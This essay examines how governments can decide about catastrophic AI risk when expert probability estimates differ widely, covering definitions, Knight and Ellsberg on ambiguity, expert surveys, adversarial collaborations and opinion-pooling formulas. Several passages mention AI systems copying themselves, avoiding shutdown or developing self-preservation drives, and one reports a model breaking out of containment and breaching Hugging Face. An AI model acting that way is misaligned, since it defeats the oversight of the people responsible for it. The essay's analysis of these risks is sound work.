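# Deciding what to do about catastrophic AI risk when experts disagree on its probability

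## The decision and why its uncertainty is called deep

Artificial intelligence systems are becoming more capable, and some people who study them think that a sufficiently advanced system could cause mass death, the collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others with comparable knowledge think such a catastrophe very unlikely. Their estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody has a tested model or a record of past cases that would show who is right. Governments and companies have to make decisions while the disagreement lasts. The ideas that can help them come mostly from economics, statistics and long-term policy analysis, and some are a century old.

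Suppose a developer wants to build and release a system more capable than any before it, and a government must decide whether to allow the project. Some of the government's advisers think the danger is negligible, while others think it is grave. Governments have already faced decisions of roughly this kind. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that closed two days before the suspension, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

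The government can commit a false negative by letting the project proceed when the danger is real, or a false positive by holding it back when the danger is not real. The losses from a false positive include whatever the system would have provided in the meantime, such as medical research or cheaper goods.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Two advisers' probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and the main studies use quite different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population.

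Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much lower threshold. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. They counted harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used a third wording: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This could happen without any deaths if people permanently lost control of their future. The researchers' median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk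 Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard.

Probability estimates depend heavily on which event is being estimated. The Delphi experts gave, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that nobody adds further safeguards. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance of the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, assuming rapid progress in AI. These were different experts answering different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in thresholds probably explains much of the gap. A loss of $100 billion is enough for a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study, while the Forecasting Research Institute treats the same loss, or 50 deaths, as a separate and much smaller kind of event. Its median expert gave that smaller event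 a 62% chance of happening by 2050.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* offers a cleaner comparison. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put two questions to the same people, a group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI. The first was about "existential catastrophe", defined strictly as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' initial median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. The second was about an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 1% and 32%. The ratio between the groups' medians was therefore 250 under the first definition and 32 under the second, which is still a large disagreement.

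Definitions also contain judgements about what matters. AI systems could take every important decision while billions of people live on without a say. The strict definition would not count this as a catastrophe, but the 2023 survey's wording would if the change were permanent. Saeri and colleagues concede a similar difficulty in their own scale, which places the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule next to 1 million deaths when it might belong next to 100 million. So a government has to define the event before it asks for probabilities. Otherwise it may mistake a disagreement about words or values for one about facts, or miss a real disagreement because two advisers gave the same percentage for different things.

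### Known chance and ambiguity

Even once the event is defined, the advisers still disagree about its probability. Economists have long distinguished the kinds of ignorance that can cause such disagreement, and the classic distinction comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Writers on AI mostly use "risk" in its everyday sense, so "known chance" is a clearer name for Knight's "risk".

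The difference matters to an insurer. Nobody can predict which house will burn, but a company that insures ten thousand houses can predict its total claims fairly well. Knight called this pooling of instances "consolidation". It is impossible for a catastrophe that happens to everyone at once.

Uncertainty can come from randomness in a process or from an observer's ignorance. For practical purposes, no further study will remove the uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die, but better information would reduce the uncertainty about a die that has already landed under a cup.

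Knight thought that when a person treats a single decision in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person expresses an opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels towards it as towards any other probability. Philosophers now call such a fraction a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Knight doubted that sensible people treat many of their decisions as isolated, because similar decisions recur over a lifetime, but he made an exception for a decision with one's whole fortune or life at stake. A decision about a possible AI catastrophe seems to be that kind of decision for the whole species. If so, by Knight's reasoning, the government should treat an opinion about AI much as it treats the odds at roulette. However, his account concerns one person with one opinion, and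 the government in this case has two sets of advisers with very different opinions.

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the policy research institute RAND, gave a reason to doubt that people treat the two cases alike, even in a single draw. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, a player bets on a colour and receives $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people bet on red when the choice is between red and black. When they are then offered a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most take "black or yellow".

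Each choice looks reasonable because its chance of winning is known, one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow", while the chances of the alternatives depend on the hidden mix. But no single probability for black, *b*, is consistent with both choices. If the player prefers red to black because red is likelier to win, then *b* is less than 1/3. If the player prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason, then 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, the chance of "red or yellow", so *b* is greater than 1/3.

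The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed a set of postulates under which a rational person always chooses as if weighing outcomes by definite probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow these postulates in cases like the urn nor wish to. A defender of Savage can answer that reasonable people make mistakes, and that their choices about the urn are an example. Ellsberg argued that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that a simple rule describes it. Which side is right matters for how a government should choose, but both can accept that the example shows a difference between knowing that a chance is one in three and knowing only that it lies somewhere between zero and two in three.

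This second state, uncertainty about which probabilities are right as opposed to chance with known probabilities, is called ambiguity. One way to represent it is with the set of probabilities that a decision-maker treats as reasonable when no single one is justified. For black, the set runs from 0 to 2/3.

### From the urn to deep uncertainty

Ellsberg's urn is still an orderly place. Everyone agrees how many balls it holds, how a draw works and what $100 is worth, and anyone allowed to empty it could settle the one open question in a minute. Long-range policy seldom offers so much common ground. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, another RAND study, used the term deep uncertainty for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

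- the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
- the probabilities to put on the important quantities in those models;
- the value to place on the possible outcomes.

Their example was sustainable development over the twenty-first century, and they proposed a method, robust decision making, for finding policies that perform reasonably well across many futures. The definition fits the AI case closely.

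The most obvious reason is the shortage of past cases. Nobody can count how many societies built highly advanced AI and what became of them. Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". People can use analogies instead, but they must decide which one applies. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable. The concerned participants tended to start from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, whose spread led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Either analogy supplies something like the group of instances that Knight wanted, but the answer depends heavily on which group one picks. The participants therefore disagree about the causal model before they disagree about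 any number within it.

The systems also keep changing. Even an excellent safety record for this year's models would be evidence only about those models, and the government is asking about a more capable one. The pace of change also affects the forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Combining these into a single figure requires a guess about the pace, and experts disagree about that too.

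A forecast of catastrophe, unlike the published odds on a die, can also change the chance of what it predicts, because governments and companies may act on it. Lempert and colleagues regard such responses as a defining feature of long-term policy, since people who live in the future will make decisions that shape it. In the 2023 study, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the two months, and three of those six cited the new attention to AI from policymakers and the public. Some of the institute's 2026 forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident.

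This makes the two errors hard to recognise even afterwards. If a government delays a system and no catastrophe follows, the delay may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Both groups of advisers would have thought that the most likely outcome was no catastrophe.

### A worked example

Simple numbers make it easier to see which parts of the disagreement matter to the decision. Suppose the government can either proceed or delay. Proceeding causes no loss now, while delaying loses 10 units of benefits and halves the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units whenever it happens. Sceptical experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if the government proceeds, and concerned experts put it at 25%.

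| Option | Cost if no catastrophe | Cost if catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe, sceptical experts | Chance of catastrophe, concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Delay | 10 | 1,010 | 0.05% | 12.5% |

The costs and the assumption that delay halves the chance are illustrative and don't come from any study. Someone who counts all the generations lost to extinction would want a figure far above 1,000. The two probabilities are the initial medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Those participants were forecasting an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind by 2100, with whatever precautions they expected the world to take, whereas the example concerns the effect of one government's decision about one system.

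The example is also easier for the decision-maker than deep uncertainty would be. Everyone in it agrees on what delay achieves and on the scale of costs, so only the probability is in dispute, much as in Ellsberg's urn, but that is enough to divide the advisers. The sceptics weight each cost by its probability and expect proceeding to cost 1 unit and delay to cost 10.5, so they advise the government to proceed. The concerned experts, using the same table, expect proceeding to cost 250 units and delay to cost 135, so they advise it to wait.

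## Collecting expert estimates and finding out why they differ

In the worked example, the government's advisers have given it two numbers, 0.1% and 25%. Before using either, it should find out who produced them, what question those people answered, and whether more discussion would bring the numbers together. Famous researchers' public statements are little help. Many have given their "p(doom)", meaning their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who both helped to found modern AI, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn of its dangers. Surveys at least put the same question to many people, and their organisers usually explain how they chose the respondents.

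### What the surveys found

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead, proved unusually accurate. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the median under slow progress was 0.08%.

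The panel thinks the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, is much more likely. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. In an earlier tournament, though, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts for mass death. They seem to accept that AI can do serious harm, but doubt that the harm would grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

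Saeri and colleagues recruited their Delphi panel through a database of experts, nominations from colleagues, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The 272 who took part came from 37 countries. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

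The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody added safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, it exceeded 10% for five, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures record belief, and they describe 10% as only a convenient line for comparing risks. Readers cannot add the 18 figures together or use them to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the experts did not estimate that chance and the catastrophes are probably not independent.

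Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out the financial and political alternatives when it described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". A participant could have given the same answer while thinking of a $100 billion loss in which nobody died. The University of Queensland, where one of the lead researchers works, included those alternatives in its announcement (2026).

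People who work on the problem full-time give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who were due to attend the same meeting estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question did not limit the cause to AI. A high median from this group is unsurprising, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of reducing it.

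Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports 3,718 researchers' answers to an open question in a University College London survey, "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came first at 10.6%, while 4.0% named alignment and control (whether advanced systems will act on human values and stay under human direction) and only 3.4% named existential risk. Karanam presents this as a corrective to talk of extinction, but the 3.4% is a share of people, so it does not contradict any of the probabilities in the other surveys. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is happening already.

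Many of the figures still in circulation come from two older studies. The institute ran the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The table below includes the medians for AI experts and superforecasters from Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute. The second study is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, their median estimate for the chance of extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

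| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Median, unless marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| AI experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
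| Delphi experts, September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean, no new safeguards) |
| AI researchers, University College London survey | Existential risk as greatest worry | No date | 3.4% of respondents (not a probability) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI | No date, or within 100 years | 5% or 10% |
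| Sceptical and concerned forecasters, 2023, after discussion | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% (sceptical), 20% (concerned) |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% (experts), 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

### How much of the spread comes from the questions

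The highest probability in the table is nearly 600 times the lowest, but much of that range exists because the estimates answer different questions. The 2022 tournament is a fairly clean test of this because the same groups answered several questions. When the event changed from near-extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity, the experts' median rose fourfold and the superforecasters' almost sixfold. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 had a larger effect, raising the median probability of mass death from 0.35% to 12% among experts, a factor of 34, and from 0.01% to 2.13% among superforecasters, a factor of more than 200.

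Assumptions about progress have a similar effect. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

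For the same events by 2100, the experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for mass death and eight times for extinction. Changing the question can therefore change an answer as much as switching between these groups. Differences in the questions also make trends hard to identify. The 2026 experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress, and the 2022 experts gave 12% with no condition, but they were also different people, recruited in different ways.

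However, the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the worked example answered the same question, so differences between questions cannot explain why their two numbers differ.

### Eight weeks of argument

To find out why, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

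For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen slightly, to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%, but many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

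In the worked example, these final figures would not change either side's advice. The sceptics would now expect a loss of 1.2 units from proceeding and 10.6 from delaying, while the concerned group would expect losses of 200 and 110.

The groups do not seem to disagree because they misunderstand each other. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change each side's view of the long-run danger. One of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

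A stronger one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding. In July 2026 Axios reported a relevant incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The sceptics gave their 0.12% estimate three years earlier and might give a different one now.

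The remaining disagreements were mostly about the longer run. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They differed on how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

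The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Their disagreement about 2100 is therefore partly about timing.

The rest of the disagreement may come from how people reason. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for prediction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account suggested that this difference comes from what each side has to argue, not from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have to make them, and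 that an argument that fails to persuade careful forecasters is probably too weak. The reply has some force, but it assumes that careful forecasters would recognise a sound argument of this kind, which nobody has tested.

Eleven people a side, chosen because they disagreed, cannot represent experts in general, but the much larger 2022 tournament ended the same way after four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as an ideal reasoner would. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Scholars often keep their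 views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects. Only about 34% said that anyone had changed their beliefs, while about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Whether sceptics know less about AI safety

Experts may disagree because the sceptics haven't encountered the arguments for catastrophic AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning and found two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Those who held the "tool" view tended to know less about the AI safety literature. About 63% of all respondents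 had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Participants' views hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology.

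The adversarial collaboration is even harder to reconcile with this explanation, because its sceptics remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the case for concern. Unfamiliarity may explain why some engineers dismiss the danger, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people do.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

If experts cannot say where their probability estimates come from, and argument does not change the estimates, a government might reasonably ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that it should. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI development because of a forecast must therefore justify the forecast to the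 public. The justification could come from past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's record, and they argue that all three are missing for extinction from AI.

An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which past cases it uses. Forecasters of AI risk have used cases as different as the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are largely right about human extinction, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did start from different precedents. Their argument is weaker for smaller disasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that some risks, such as cybercrime, have a history on which an estimate can partly be based.

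A theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is a chain of judgements. Hadshar cites one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, covering the period to 2070. Carlsmith gave these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

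- 65% that advanced systems of the relevant kind become feasible to build;
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- 40% that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones which do;
- 65% that some deployed systems then seek power with severe effects, such as over $1 trillion of damage.

The product of the four estimates, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, is about 14%. The chain is useful because a critic can see which step to dispute. But every step is someone's opinion, and a reader who halves all four numbers gets less than 1%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, states that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

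Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare disasters from a forecaster's track record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never reports a probability below a floor, ε, of 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the 1% of events less likely than that, so their average scores are almost identical. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the average gap is of order ε². Chance makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), so detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the gap is of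 order ε³, and detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion.

That result depends on scoring rare events together with common ones. When rare events are scored separately, a few hundred forecasts can be enough to expose exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this doesn't solve the problem for AI catastrophe, because the 300 events would have to be ones that can be checked soon, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

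Forecasters can build a track record on the steps that lead towards a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters'. These scores partly undermine that advice, although accuracy about 2025 is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

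The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on the distant questions. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outperformed experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Members of a small community might be able to do that without knowing any more about AI.

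Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI can change the world, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the safety community. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. A reader of their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that danger.

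AI Impacts similarly replies that there is no alternative to guessing. Deciding to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on how large its benefits and harms will be, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. In the worked example, a government that rejects both advisers' numbers still has to proceed or delay, and proceeding makes sense only if the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor show that 5% or 10% is not a measurement, but not that a government may act as if the probability were close to zero.

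Another of the essay's readers raised a problem that better forecasters would not solve. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the danger, but a single p(doom) already includes whatever precautions the forecaster expects. A low figure from someone who expects strict regulation is therefore no argument against regulation. Analysts can't describe a world without mitigation as easily for AI as for climate change, because AI companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. The Delphi study's two scenarios, with and without pragmatic safeguards, partly address the problem. However, Saeri and colleagues described those safeguards only briefly and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

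### Where the asking goes wrong

Some errors in expert estimates come from who takes part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world.

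AI Impacts did more than most to limit selection bias. It contacted every researcher it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues, paid those who took part, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Only 15% responded. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so activists did not produce that figure. It is unknown whether the other 85% would have given a similar estimate.

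Wording affects even experts' estimates. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% for human inability to control AI systems causing the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The more specific description probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

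Very small probabilities cause the most trouble because few people have any feel for them. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered it optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller. When the institute surveyed the public, it asked one group for the chance of extinction as a percentage. It first showed another group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

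AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole-number percentage would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Thinking more about the subject should probably correct such a mistake, yet researchers who have thought about it a lot give estimates as high as the others' or somewhat higher. An AI Impacts employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible than the public, but conceded that few people have studied forecasts of low probabilities. A government can run a simple check by asking half its experts for percentages and half for odds. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the experts probably had no definite probability in mind until someone asked for one.

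## Combining estimates that disagree

More argument is unlikely to bring the two groups' estimates of 0.1% and 25% together, so the government's analysts may want to combine them into one number using a formula, which statisticians call pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three main kinds of formula. In the worked example, these give results from 0.03% to 12.6%.

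### Three formulas

The simplest is the arithmetic mean, or linear pooling. Each expert's probability *p* gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, 0.1% and 25% give 12.55%.

The geometric mean of the odds, or logarithmic pooling, starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), and then averages the logarithms:

log o = w₁ log o₁ + w₂ log o₂ + … + wₙ log oₙ

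The sceptics' odds are 1 to 999 and the concerned experts' are 1 to 3. Multiplying them gives 1 to 2,997, and the square root of that is about 1 to 55, or a probability of 1.8%.

Multiplicative pooling treats each expert's opinion as a separate piece of evidence that moves everyone from a shared starting point, o₀. For two experts:

o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀)

If the starting point is even odds, the combined odds are 1 to 2,997, a probability of 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate. If the starting point is 1%, the sceptics' evidence divides the odds by about 10, the concerned experts' evidence multiplies them by 33, and the resulting probability is 3.2%.

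| Formula | Pooled probability | Expected cost of proceeding | Expected cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 125.5 | 72.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Multiplicative, starting from 50% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Multiplicative, starting from 1% | 3.2% | 32.0 | 26.0 |

Given the same expert opinions and costs, the government would delay under the arithmetic mean and proceed, by a small margin, under the geometric mean.

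### What the formulas assume

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, with no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the overall probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The arithmetic mean therefore suits an adviser who thinks that one camp is basically right but can't tell which. It also makes the higher estimate dominate. If one camp's estimate were 25% and the sceptics lowered theirs from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 12.55% to 12.50%.

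The same change would reduce the geometric mean from 1.8% to 0.06%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because an expert who gives a very low probability may have good evidence for it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets the method as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence.

However, the same sensitivity gives anyone with a near-zero estimate nearly a veto. An estimate of exactly 0%, such as the one attributed to Yann LeCun, would make the pooled probability zero even if a thousand other experts said 50%. If another expert said exactly 100%, the formula would be undefined. Dietrich and List avoid this problem by requiring every possibility to have a probability above zero. But a careless estimate of one in a billion would still have enormous influence, and people are bad at judging such small numbers.

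The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it is externally Bayesian. This means that when everyone interprets new information in the same way, updating each expert's estimate before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each expert multiplies their odds by ten, so the sceptics move to 1% and the concerned experts to 77%. The arithmetic mean of these updated estimates is 39%, but averaging first and then updating gives 59%. The geometric mean gives 15% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that a formula without this property lets someone manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose information.

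A defender of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the alarming test result is a reason to trust the concerned experts more, because they thought it more likely than the sceptics did. Averaging first and then updating automatically raises their weight from 50% to 76%, which accounts for the whole difference between 39% and 59%. The geometric mean with fixed weights gives no extra weight to experts who expected the result.

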